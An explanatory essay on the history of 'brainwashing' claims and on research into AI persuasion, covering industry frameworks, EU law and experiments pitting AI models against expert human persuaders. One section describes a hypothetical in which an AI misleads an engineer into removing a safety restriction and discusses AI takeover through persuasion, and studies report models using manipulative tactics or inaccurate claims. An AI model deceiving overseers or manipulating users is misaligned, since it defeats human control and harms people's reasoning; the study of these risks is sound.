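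In the late 1960s and early 1970s, young people in the West began joining new religions such as the Hare Krishna movement and the Unification Church, whose members believe that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. The converts were often middle-class and well educated. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Unification Church* entry, some gave up college to collect money on the streets for as many as 18 hours a day. Many married a stranger whom Moon had picked for them. The converts' parents were as baffled as the people who had watched Cardinal Mindszenty confess, and many of them also blamed brainwashing.

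The prison research did not fit converts to new religions well. Schein and Lifton had studied people who could not leave, whereas most converts had joined voluntarily and were not locked in. Opponents of the new religions therefore changed the theory. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Brainwashing* entry, they began to speak of "second-order brainwashing", which supposedly worked through affection and friendship and was even more effective than the Communists' use of force. By the 1980s, as *Psychiatric Testimony in "Cult" Litigation* (1987) notes, former members were suing groups they had joined voluntarily and comparing their "psychological captivity" to a kidnapping. But if friendliness can count as captivity, it is hard to distinguish brainwashing from what happens in an ordinary church or student fraternity.

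Patty Hearst's case was much closer to the prisoners' experience. In 1974 the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small armed left-wing group, kidnapped the 19-year-old heiress and kept her in a closet for several weeks. A camera later recorded her robbing a bank with them. The historian Rebecca Lemov said in a 2025 interview with Harvard's news office that four leading experts told the jury in 1976 that Hearst had gone through the same thing as the prisoners in Korea. Hearst said, "I accommodated my thoughts to coincide with theirs." The jury convicted her, but it had to decide whether she was guilty of robbery, not whether her beliefs had changed.

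Some parents hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped adult converts and held them until they renounced their faith. The British sociologist Eileen Barker recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011) that this could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Some converts returned to their movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, a British group that campaigned against the new religions, of kidnapping and causing bodily harm to a 32-year-old Scientologist. Deprogrammers used physical force, which most of the religions did not. This could be justified only if the converts could not have left without help.

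Fear of the new religions grew after November 1978, when more than 900 members of the People's Temple died with their leader, Jim Jones, at Jonestown, the group's settlement in Guyana. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes a survey two months later that asked people in Washington about several religious groups, including one the pollsters had made up. One in ten said they had heard of the invented group, and more than a quarter had an unfavourable view of it. Yet the campaigners' literature had not featured the People's Temple before the deaths.

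### How many people joined the Unification Church?

Barker began studying the Unification Church in the 1970s, after a member complained to her that another sociologist was relying on the press and one disaffected former member. She insisted on independent funding and on a complete list of British members, from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

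She also followed more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops, where the brainwashing supposedly took place, in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent of the guests did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator's (1984) review of her book reports that ten per cent joined for more than a week and four per cent were full-time members two years later. An American psychiatrist, Marc Galanter, got very similar results with 104 potential recruits.

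Barker supplied the base rate missing from the public argument. Parents whose son had joined had no reason to hear about the nine other guests who went home. People also greatly overestimated the movement's size. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, the station was inundated with complaints, and the chairman of FAIR protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, since the church was losing members almost as fast as it gained them.

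Her figures rule out an irresistible technique, but they do not show that the workshops had no effect. Four per cent is a large share of people to give up their careers after a short course, about eight times the share of American prisoners in Korea who refused to go home. The comparison is crude because the workshop guests had volunteered and the prisoners had not. Still, it suggests that friendly attention to people who are already curious wins more converts than a prison camp does.

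It is harder to say what won the guests over. Recruiters flattered them and, according to The Spectator, never left them alone. But Barker (2018) argues in *The Unification Church* that outsiders overlooked how many young people found the religious teaching itself attractive. To separate the effect of the flattery from that of the teaching, a researcher would have to compare guests who heard the same lectures with and without the flattery.

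Critics called Barker an apologist for the church. She had attended conferences it sponsored, though some of her fellow sociologists thought scholars should refuse such invitations. Her head count is still fairly trustworthy, because it agrees with Galanter's and the church had no wish to advertise how many people turned it down. Her opponents, mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, had a worse problem with their evidence because they relied heavily on former members who had been deprogrammed. These people condemned their old groups much more strongly than those who had left by themselves.

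### What the psychologists and the courts decided

The best-known of these opponents was Margaret Singer, an American psychologist who had studied prisoners returned from Korea. In the 1980s the American Psychological Association (APA) asked her to chair a task force on "deceptive and indirect" methods of persuasion and control.

In early 1987, before Singer's task force had finished its report, the American Psychological Association (APA) opposed her in court. She was an expert witness for David Molko and Tracy Leal, two former members of the Unification Church who were suing it in California. The APA and a group of scholars, including Barker, submitted a brief arguing that her theory of coercive persuasion was not a meaningful scientific concept. They pointed out that the plaintiffs had repeatedly admitted that nobody used force or threats to keep them. The methods Singer objected to included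 flattery, prayer, lectures, singing and hiking. The APA withdrew its name in March, saying that it wanted to wait for the task force's report and was not disowning the argument. The following year the California Supreme Court let Molko and Leal pursue a claim for fraud, because recruiters had allegedly hidden which church they belonged to.

The APA board responsible for Singer's task force rejected its report on 11 May 1987. In a memorandum, the board told the task force that the report lacked "scientific rigor" and an even-handed critical approach, and asked the members not to circulate it without mentioning the rejection (American Psychological Association, 1987). One outside reviewer, Jeffrey Fisher, complained that the task force had relied on newspaper stories and had no data for its claim that a significant share of members of the groups it studied were harmed. The other, Benjamin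 Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that the word "brainwashing" explained nothing, and that psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion of any kind and should admit it.

Sceptics have often cited this memorandum as the profession's verdict on brainwashing, but the board said it did not have enough information to take a position. It had turned down a poor report, and it did not deny that religious groups sometimes manipulate their members or that people can be brainwashed. Fisher's main complaint was that the field had no good data, which is as much a problem for someone who confidently denies the harm as for someone who asserts it.

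The most influential court ruling came three years later. Steven Fishman, charged with using the mail to defraud courts of settlement money from shareholder lawsuits, pleaded insanity, partly on the grounds that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. He wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify, but Jensen (1990), in *United States v. Fishman*, refused to let either of them present their theory of thought reform to the jury. The judge explained that most people will give their money to a mugger with a knife, and scientists generally accept that the threat overcomes an ordinary person's will. He said Singer and Ofshe were making a similar claim about something more like a harmless beggar, and scientists did not agree that a beggar could have that effect or on how to measure it.

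Judge Jensen was applying a legal test of whether a theory is generally accepted among experts. A true theory can fail that test if most experts do not yet believe it. The two sides had submitted equal numbers of statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists, and he concluded that, at best, experts disagreed about whether the theory was generally accepted. He also rejected the government's claim that Schein and Lifton thought physical force was essential to thought reform, and he let Singer give her opinion of Fishman's mental state as long as she did not draw on the theory.

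The judge gave considerable weight to the APA's rejection of Singer's report, which he dated to October 1988, well over a year too late. The ruling and the memorandum show that Singer had failed to prove her case. Because the ruling relied partly on the memorandum, they are not independent findings against brainwashing.

### The cost of leaving

In *The Blacklisting of a Concept* (1997), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki accused a majority of scholars in his field of denying brainwashing a fair scientific trial. He also argued that they had misunderstood the concept, because they kept showing that it could not explain why people joined a group, when it was meant to explain why established members found it so hard to leave.

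Zablocki's central term was "exit costs", the costs a member expects if he leaves. *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) presents brainwashing as one of several things that can raise them. Zablocki (2005) suggests thinking of exit costs as the bribe it would take to get someone to leave. A student who joined a commune last month might leave for $1,000. A woman who has lived there for 12 years, has no savings, and would lose her husband and all her friends might refuse $1 million. She has not lost her free will, and she may not believe everything the leader says.

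Zablocki argued that some groups deliberately make it harder for members to leave. They break down a member's old identity, make him confess repeatedly, and alternate harsh treatment with affection until he depends on the group for both his beliefs and his self-respect. If this works, he becomes a "deployable agent", someone who goes on obeying when nobody is watching. This made the theory testable. Zablocki accepted that if members obeyed only under pressure, they were merely complying, and the case would count against his theory.

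Other scholars were not persuaded. *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* summarises a reply by the sociologist David Bromley, who called the concept vague and ultimately untestable. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020) finds that scholars on both sides were unclear about whether the word meant a state of mind or a programme that a group runs. Zablocki defined it as a programme, whether or not it succeeds, so by his definition a group could be brainwashing people without changing anyone's mind. This is confusing, because most people associate the word with a changed mind.

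He had a better case on exit costs, which does not depend on the word "brainwashing". Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) reports on interviews with people who had grown up in such groups. Many had put off leaving because they would have had to break with their parents, a reason that involves no special technique. Barker found that most of the first generation born into the Unification Church eventually left, so high exit costs can delay leaving for years without preventing it.

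Zablocki compared members of abusive groups to battered wives, who often stay because they overestimate what they would lose by leaving. Lawmakers in England and Wales have since recognised something similar. The Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. A man might cut his wife off from her friends, take her wages and check her phone. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he hit her, but they do have to show that he did such things repeatedly and that they had a serious effect on her, such as distress that disrupted her daily life.

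They also do not have to prove that she lost her free will or changed her beliefs, the points on which Singer's testimony failed. A court can examine what the man did and how his wife lived as a result. The law shows that a state can act against this kind of control without a theory of brainwashing. However, it does not cover religious groups as such, and Parliament's decision to pass it is not scientific evidence.

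### Two recent histories

Two recent histories argue that brainwashing still matters as a subject. One of them, *Dark Persuasion* (2021) by the psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale, follows it from Pavlov to social media. According to The New Republic's review, Dimsdale compares Patty Hearst's kidnapping with the way leaders such as Jim Jones cut their followers off from the outside world.

Dimsdale is also wary of inventing a mental condition to explain behaviour that has a simpler cause. The term "Stockholm syndrome" comes from a 1973 bank siege in which hostages seemed to side with the robbers against the police. Dimsdale cites a 1977 study of 77 sieges, which found that four times as many hostages died during assaults by security forces as were killed by their captors. A hostage who feared the police more than the robbers may have judged the danger correctly.

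Lemov, in *The Instability of Truth* (2025), defines brainwashing as coercion combined with persuasion, and she finds elements of it in cults, social media and AI companions. She thinks it works on people's emotions more than on their ideas, so intelligence is no defence. That is plausible, and it would help explain why so many graduates joined the Unification Church. But she also says there is no protection against it, which is hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent of Barker's guests who went home. Her definition also has the same problem as "second-order brainwashing", because it covers both Hearst's confinement in a closet and a social media feed.

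The evidence from the new religions counts against the idea that a skilled recruiter can convert almost anyone, or that a weekend of lectures and flattery leaves people unable to walk away. But it is consistent with the more modest claim that isolation, dependency and group pressure can hold people and shape what they say and do. Jonestown is the most extreme example. Jones's followers lived in a jungle settlement far from anyone who might have argued with him, and they had rehearsed a mass suicide several times. Nobody knows how many of them believed in it at the end. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and Jones's people shot several others who tried to escape.

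## What do people fear from AI persuasion?

People fear at least four things. Some worry that an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Others worry that campaigns, governments and fraudsters will use AI to persuade huge numbers of people cheaply. People also worry that the assistants and companions they talk to every day will slowly shape their views, and that an AI will win over the people who are supposed to control it. Someone can think an irresistible AI is unrealistic and still worry about a chatbot that befriends a lonely teenager.

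### An AI that could talk anyone into anything

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence. Three years later Elon Musk wrote that many people would get "one-shotted" (a gaming term for being killed with a single blow) by super-persuasive AI, and that he might be one of them. Tadepalli (2026) quotes both posts in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* to show that even the industry's leaders have this worry.

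Neither man said how persuasive he meant. Altman's prediction could describe an AI somewhat better than the best salesman alive, or one that could make a bishop renounce his faith in an afternoon. Musk's post suggests something closer to the second, which is an old idea in science fiction. In Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), hackers who glance at a pattern on a screen lose their minds. In Max Barry's *Lexicon* (2013), trained agents control strangers by speaking a few nonsense words chosen to suit each victim's personality. The victims in these novels never weigh the message, so being clever or stubborn does not help them. Edward Hunter made much the same claim about brainwashing.

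In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes set a lower and much more exact bar. Suppose you tell people that they are about to talk to an AI that can fake pictures and videos and may be lying to them, then let them talk to it for as long as they like. Barnes would call the AI highly competent at persuasion if about half of them came away trusting it more than their other sources of information, and kept doing so for the next few days. A few days would be enough because people who trust the AI will come back before the effect wears off.

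Barnes thought there was a 15 per cent chance that this would become possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan and carry out long projects. She called her numbers "very made-up".

She thought it possible mainly because an AI could get so much practice. A company could pay people $20 an hour to chat with its AI and then report their opinions, and $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. But she noted that what people say straight after a conversation doesn't always match what they believe, so the AI might learn to get agreement rather than change minds. The Army psychiatrists who met prisoners coming out of Korea had the same difficulty telling who had been converted and who had only complied.

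Barnes also gave an evolutionary reason to doubt that highly competent persuasion is possible. Our ancestors did better if they could manipulate others without being manipulated themselves, so there should be few easy tricks left that work on everyone. She mentioned MKUltra as a failed attempt to find one, though she had the impression it was not very carefully run. *slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that evolution also made people good at persuading. People's success in having children has long depended on persuading one another and hardly at all on mathematics, so an AI should find it harder to surpass us at persuasion than at mathematics.

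These arguments are fairly strong when the message is short and comes from a stranger, the kind people have had most reason to guard against, but weaker when it comes from someone we have known and trusted for months.

### How good is "superhuman"?

In two essays for Forethought, a research organisation, the writer Linch tried to pin the word "superhuman" down. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (October 2026) sorts persuasive ability into four rough tiers:

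- **Median human:** an ordinary person.
- **Median professional:** a typical professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating.
- **Peak human:** the best people in their field, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in political conversation.
- **Superhuman:** meaningfully better than the peak in several important ways.

Linch's second essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026), argues that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive without being hypnotic or using what he calls "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack a person's thinking as a hacker hijacks a program. He asks readers to imagine an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics. Clinton never won half the popular vote in a presidential election, so an AI could be much better than he was and win a great many elections while still leaving millions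 of people unmoved.

The tiers show how wide the gap is between a good salesman and mind control, but they are harder to use for measuring persuasive ability. Clinton had a party, a staff and good timing, and nobody can say how much of his success came from persuasion alone. Linch also defines persuasion very broadly. He includes lying, flattery, founding a religion, and convincing each general that the other generals support a coup, and leaves out only threats and bribes that take no skill. An AI might be excellent at some of these forms of persuasion and hopeless at others.

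That is partly why, in December, he placed current AI between professional and peak human level at persuasion in laboratory conversations, but only between median and professional level in the real world. In a note to the same essay, he said recent evidence of AI speeding up AI research had made him think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do all of AI research by itself. If it doesn't, Altman may have been wrong to expect superhuman persuasion first.

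### Cheap persuasion in huge numbers

An AI can be useful to a fraudster without being an exceptional persuader. A man who calls 50 pensioners a day has to be quite persuasive to make a living. Software that could call 50,000 a day would find him five victims even if it failed 9,999 times out of 10,000.

Advertisers and governments might also want to use AI to persuade people. Barnes noted that companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and guessed that governments spend tens of billions a year on propaganda. She cited estimates that party workers write about one in every 200 Chinese social media posts to improve opinion of the government, and thought this work was well suited to automation.

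This fear can come true on a large scale only if the cost of writing messages is the main thing holding propagandists back. The main obstacle might instead be that hardly anyone reads them. Someone who ignores ten political texts a week can ignore a hundred, and voters may also get AI messages from the other side. Tadepalli takes the threat to elections seriously in principle, but thinks AI cannot make people listen even though it can win a debate.

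His point is less reassuring about fraud. A fraudster needs only a few victims and tries to keep others from advising them, whereas a campaign has to persuade many thousands of voters while its opponents argue back. AI could therefore cost many people their savings even if it never swings an election.

### Companions and assistants

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, suggested that increasingly human-like AI systems might form lasting relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result. They also pointed out that a system can persuade people even if no one designed it to.

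Barnes described two ways this might happen. In one, a company creates AI companions tailored to each user. After some months, about half of users have an emotional bond with their companion, and the companion affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Unlike with a real partner, someone else can choose the companion's opinions.

In the other scenario, an assistant earns trust by being right about things people can check. If it is always right about train times and tax forms, its user may start asking it about immigration or vaccines, where she can't easily judge its answers. Eventually she gets most of her news from its summaries.

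Barnes gave each of these a 30 per cent chance on the same terms as before, twice the chance she gave highly competent persuasion. They depend more on time than on exceptional skill. She thought friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do. No political party can afford to provide a friend for every voter, but AI could make that possible.

AI persuasion could also happen without anyone planning it. A man might suspect that his sister cheated him out of an inheritance and talk to his AI assistant about it most evenings, giving higher ratings to the answers that take his side. If the company trains its AI on ratings like his, the assistant will learn to take his side more often, and after six months he may be certain of what he once only suspected. The assistant would have strengthened a belief he already had, whereas people in the 1950s feared captors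 who replaced beliefs with new ones.

To endanger society and not just individuals, AI assistants would have to push large numbers of people in the same direction, or make them all more certain of what they already thought. Barnes feared that governments could use the technology to make dictatorship more stable, and that elsewhere people might retreat into closed groups, each with an AI that confirmed its views. In her most pessimistic scenario, she added that "maybe" people could be "mind-hacked" by a short video, but most of her worries did not depend on that.

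She was also wary of her own subject. She had the impression that past predictions of a collapse in public reasoning had mostly been wrong, so she thought such a claim needed more evidence than usual.

### An AI that persuades its overseers

AI safety researchers worry most about an AI whose aims conflict with those of the people who built it. Such an AI might not be able to do much in the world by itself, but it could persuade people to act for it. Linch considers superhuman manipulation a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely ways that AI could take control from humans. It might be enough for the AI to persuade a few engineers or officials with the right permissions, rather than the public.

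*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that by the time AI is capable of such persuasion, it will usually be in people's interest to believe what it tells them. The danger then depends on whether they notice when something is wrong and care enough to look into it. People tend instead to picture a cunning machine begging a guard to let it out, which the paper argues is a mistake.

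Suppose an engineer called Priya uses an AI to review the software that limits what her company's other AI systems can do. It has made 300 recommendations, and every one she checked was correct. It then recommends removing a restriction that it falsely describes as redundant. Checking would take her two days, and her team is behind schedule, so she approves the change. Priya relied on the AI's good record, much as she would with a trusted colleague, so it could mislead her without any special talent for persuasion.

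Her company could protect itself by having a second AI check the first, or by requiring two people to investigate any change to the restrictions. The second AI helps only if it does not share the first one's aims, and the second person helps only if he investigates the change himself instead of just approving it.

Barnes and Linch seem to disagree sharply about how much AI persuasion matters, but much of the disagreement is about what to count. Barnes thought the danger from persuasion was perhaps ten times smaller than the danger from AI with the wrong aims, but was counting only the part of the problem that would remain if AI did not have the wrong aims. Linch thinks persuasion is among the most important abilities to worry about, and includes an AI that uses persuasion to take over. Barnes also suggested that about a quarter of the disasters caused by AI with the wrong aims would involve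 persuasion across a whole society, and that nearly all would involve some deception.

### What companies and the European Union do about it

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. The current wording is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was published in April and was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*). A model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google gives no figure for how large a change is substantial, and it calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is so new.

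If a model reaches the threshold, Google must make a case that its safeguards are good enough, and a governance body must accept that case before the public can use the model. Google may consider whether rival models already offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. It also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model, though far less than for an AI that could automate AI research, because it thinks manipulation would do its damage more slowly and society could defend itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes testing by outsiders.

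Google classes manipulation as misuse, which fits a government or a fraudster using AI. It fits the man with the inheritance less well, because nobody is misusing his assistant. An AI that deceives Priya would come under a separate part of Google's framework, which covers models that could get around human oversight.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four serious risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI acting autonomously. In April 2025, eighteen months after Altman's prediction, the company took persuasion off the list. It said it would deal with it through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

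Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, now in version 3.4, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous but said this ability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

The European Union has gone further and made some manipulation illegal. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit weaknesses such as age or disability. But the ban applies only where the practice causes significant harm or is likely to, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). In 1974, by contrast, American regulators objected to subliminal advertising as deceptive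 whether or not it worked.

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think testers should look for both. In their view, manipulation wrongs a person by getting around her reasoning, even if it fails or causes her no loss. A shopping assistant that falsely tells her a €20 kettle is about to sell out has manipulated her, but the harm is hardly significant, so Article 5 probably would not apply.

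The harm requirement keeps the law from banning every pushy advertisement. It also makes the law easier to use against a chatbot that tricks someone out of her pension than against an assistant that gradually changes her politics. In the pension case, a court can point to a lie, a decision and a loss. The change in her politics may come from thousands of small nudges over several years, with no single decision that she would clearly have made differently.

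## How persuasive is AI in experiments?

In the most demanding experiments so far, a conversation of about 15 minutes with a leading AI model shifted people's views on a policy by roughly 13 points out of 100, while champion debaters shifted them by about 8. Most of the AI's effect had faded when the researchers asked again months later. The AI seems to be more persuasive than people mainly because it can supply more facts, or apparent facts, in a few minutes.

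### How the experiments work

Most researchers use the same basic design. A participant rates from 0 to 100 how much she agrees with a statement, such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations". She then has a typed conversation with an AI or a person who tries to change her mind, and rates the statement again. A randomly chosen control group rates the same statements but has no persuasive conversation in between. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

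Researchers need the control group because people's answers drift even without persuasion. If both groups start at 40, and the persuaded group finishes at 54 while the control group finishes at 42, the effect is 12 points rather than 14. This is an average, so persuasion could have moved everyone by 12 points, or moved one person in five by 60 and the rest not at all.

Some participants may only give the answer they think the researchers want, so it helps to ask them again later.

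### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against skilled people who had strong reasons to win. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They published the paper in June and have since revised it. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policies, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

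The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. The table shows how far each group of people moved opinion and how many points further the AI models moved it.

| Persuaders | Who they were | Average effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
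| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still did better than the human persuaders on all ten policies. When the researchers estimated each person's ability separately, no one scored higher than the AI.

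Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. The change is less dramatic than it sounds, because someone who moves only from 45 to 55 counts as having switched sides.

### Holding AI to human speed

The researchers then tried to close the gap, first by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Coaching improved their results by only about one point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI's results from the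 first experiment, while the table pools three.

The coached debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers next limited the AI to about 55 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades better than people because it makes more claims that can be fact-checked. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed to human speed. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims generally persuaded more. Participants also rated the slowed AI nearly 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it, but only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them.

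More claims might help for several reasons. Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage may be worried about prices, small shops or jobs for teenagers. A human debater with a few short messages has to guess which, but an AI can cover all of them in its first reply. Alternatively, each claim might add a little to the case, or people might take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. The data do not show which explanation is right.

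The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness either. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive, so the debaters were apparently more persuasive per claim. The researchers changed the length of the AI's messages and the wait between them at the same time, so they cannot say how much each mattered.

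### Small donations

Changing a rating on a 100-point scale costs nothing, so in the fourth experiment the researchers asked for money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

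The AI, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, was more than three times as effective as experienced professional canvassers. But the sums were tiny, and the money had come from the researchers. A person who gives away 20 pence of a bonus might not agree to a monthly payment from her own bank account. The canvassers had also probably learned their trade mostly face to face, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

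Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say the results might differ for large or recurring donations, for votes, and for speech or video. Their participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and the persuaders were strangers to them. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than anyone in the experiments. The software also slowed the human persuaders by stopping them from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply.

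### How long the effects last

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

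About a seventh of AI's effect on opinion therefore lasted. Politeness can't easily explain those 1.9 points, because by then nobody was trying to persuade these people.

Repeated conversations might sustain or increase an effect, but there is little evidence yet. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation about a universal basic income shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly a third of the typical spread in opinion, while weeks of covert persuasion changed views little.

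### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The instruction to persuade with information came from an earlier, larger study published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had about 77,000 British adults talk to 19 AI models about 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion 41 per cent further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

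The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training raised its persuasive effect by only about 1.6 points, though many people had feared that bigger models would be far more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI had changed the post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a huge mass of text.

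The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. The second method worked better. The model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model. It added less than a point, on average, to the effect of the leading commercial models. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) did find a gain from training on persuasive examples, but its 835 participants read texts instead of having conversations.

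Personalisation made very little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes the participant's age, sex and politics. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. A campaign with detailed files on every voter would apparently gain little from them in conversations like these, though an assistant might learn much more about someone over several years than a few survey answers contain.

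The instructions given to the models mattered more. The researchers told the models to use one of eight approaches. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences without judging her.

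The approaches that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per claim. The strength of this link is very uncertain because there were only eight approaches to compare. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, estimate that the number of such claims accounts for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasion across models. The later experiment with slowed AI is better evidence, because the researchers deliberately restricted how much the AI could say.

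The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This does not mean that people find false claims more convincing. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model told to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. AIhub quotes David Rand, one of the senior researchers, as warning that even accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

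Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing errors. When more of their partner's claims were false, they were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A company that knows this and still trains a model to win arguments with invented statistics is manipulating people, even though the model uses no special psychological technique.

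### Does manipulation work better?

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants had to form a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. For about a third of them, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For another third, they gave the model a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The rest read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

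The researchers measured how often the model manipulated separately from how well it persuaded. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when they told it to manipulate, and 8.8 per cent when they did not. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy, and both changed more minds than the cards did.

Manipulation helped in some other cases. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that didn't conflict with its advice, but no better at reversing views that did. In the health task, it persuaded more people to switch their preferred supplement. The version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. The researchers think the model's health safeguards may have made it dull to talk to, and participants found it more repetitive on that subject.

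Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. But the model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting, just as interrogators in Korea probably beat the most stubborn prisoners hardest. None of the tactics was clearly linked to what participants did afterwards, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

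The model used manipulation in about one reply in 11 even when it wasn't instructed to, so the study compares more manipulation with less, rather than with none. It also leaves out some of the people most at risk. Tactics that fail on an online volunteer choosing between made-up supplements may work very well when a fraudster uses them to frighten a confused pensioner.

### Elections, conspiracy theories and earlier studies

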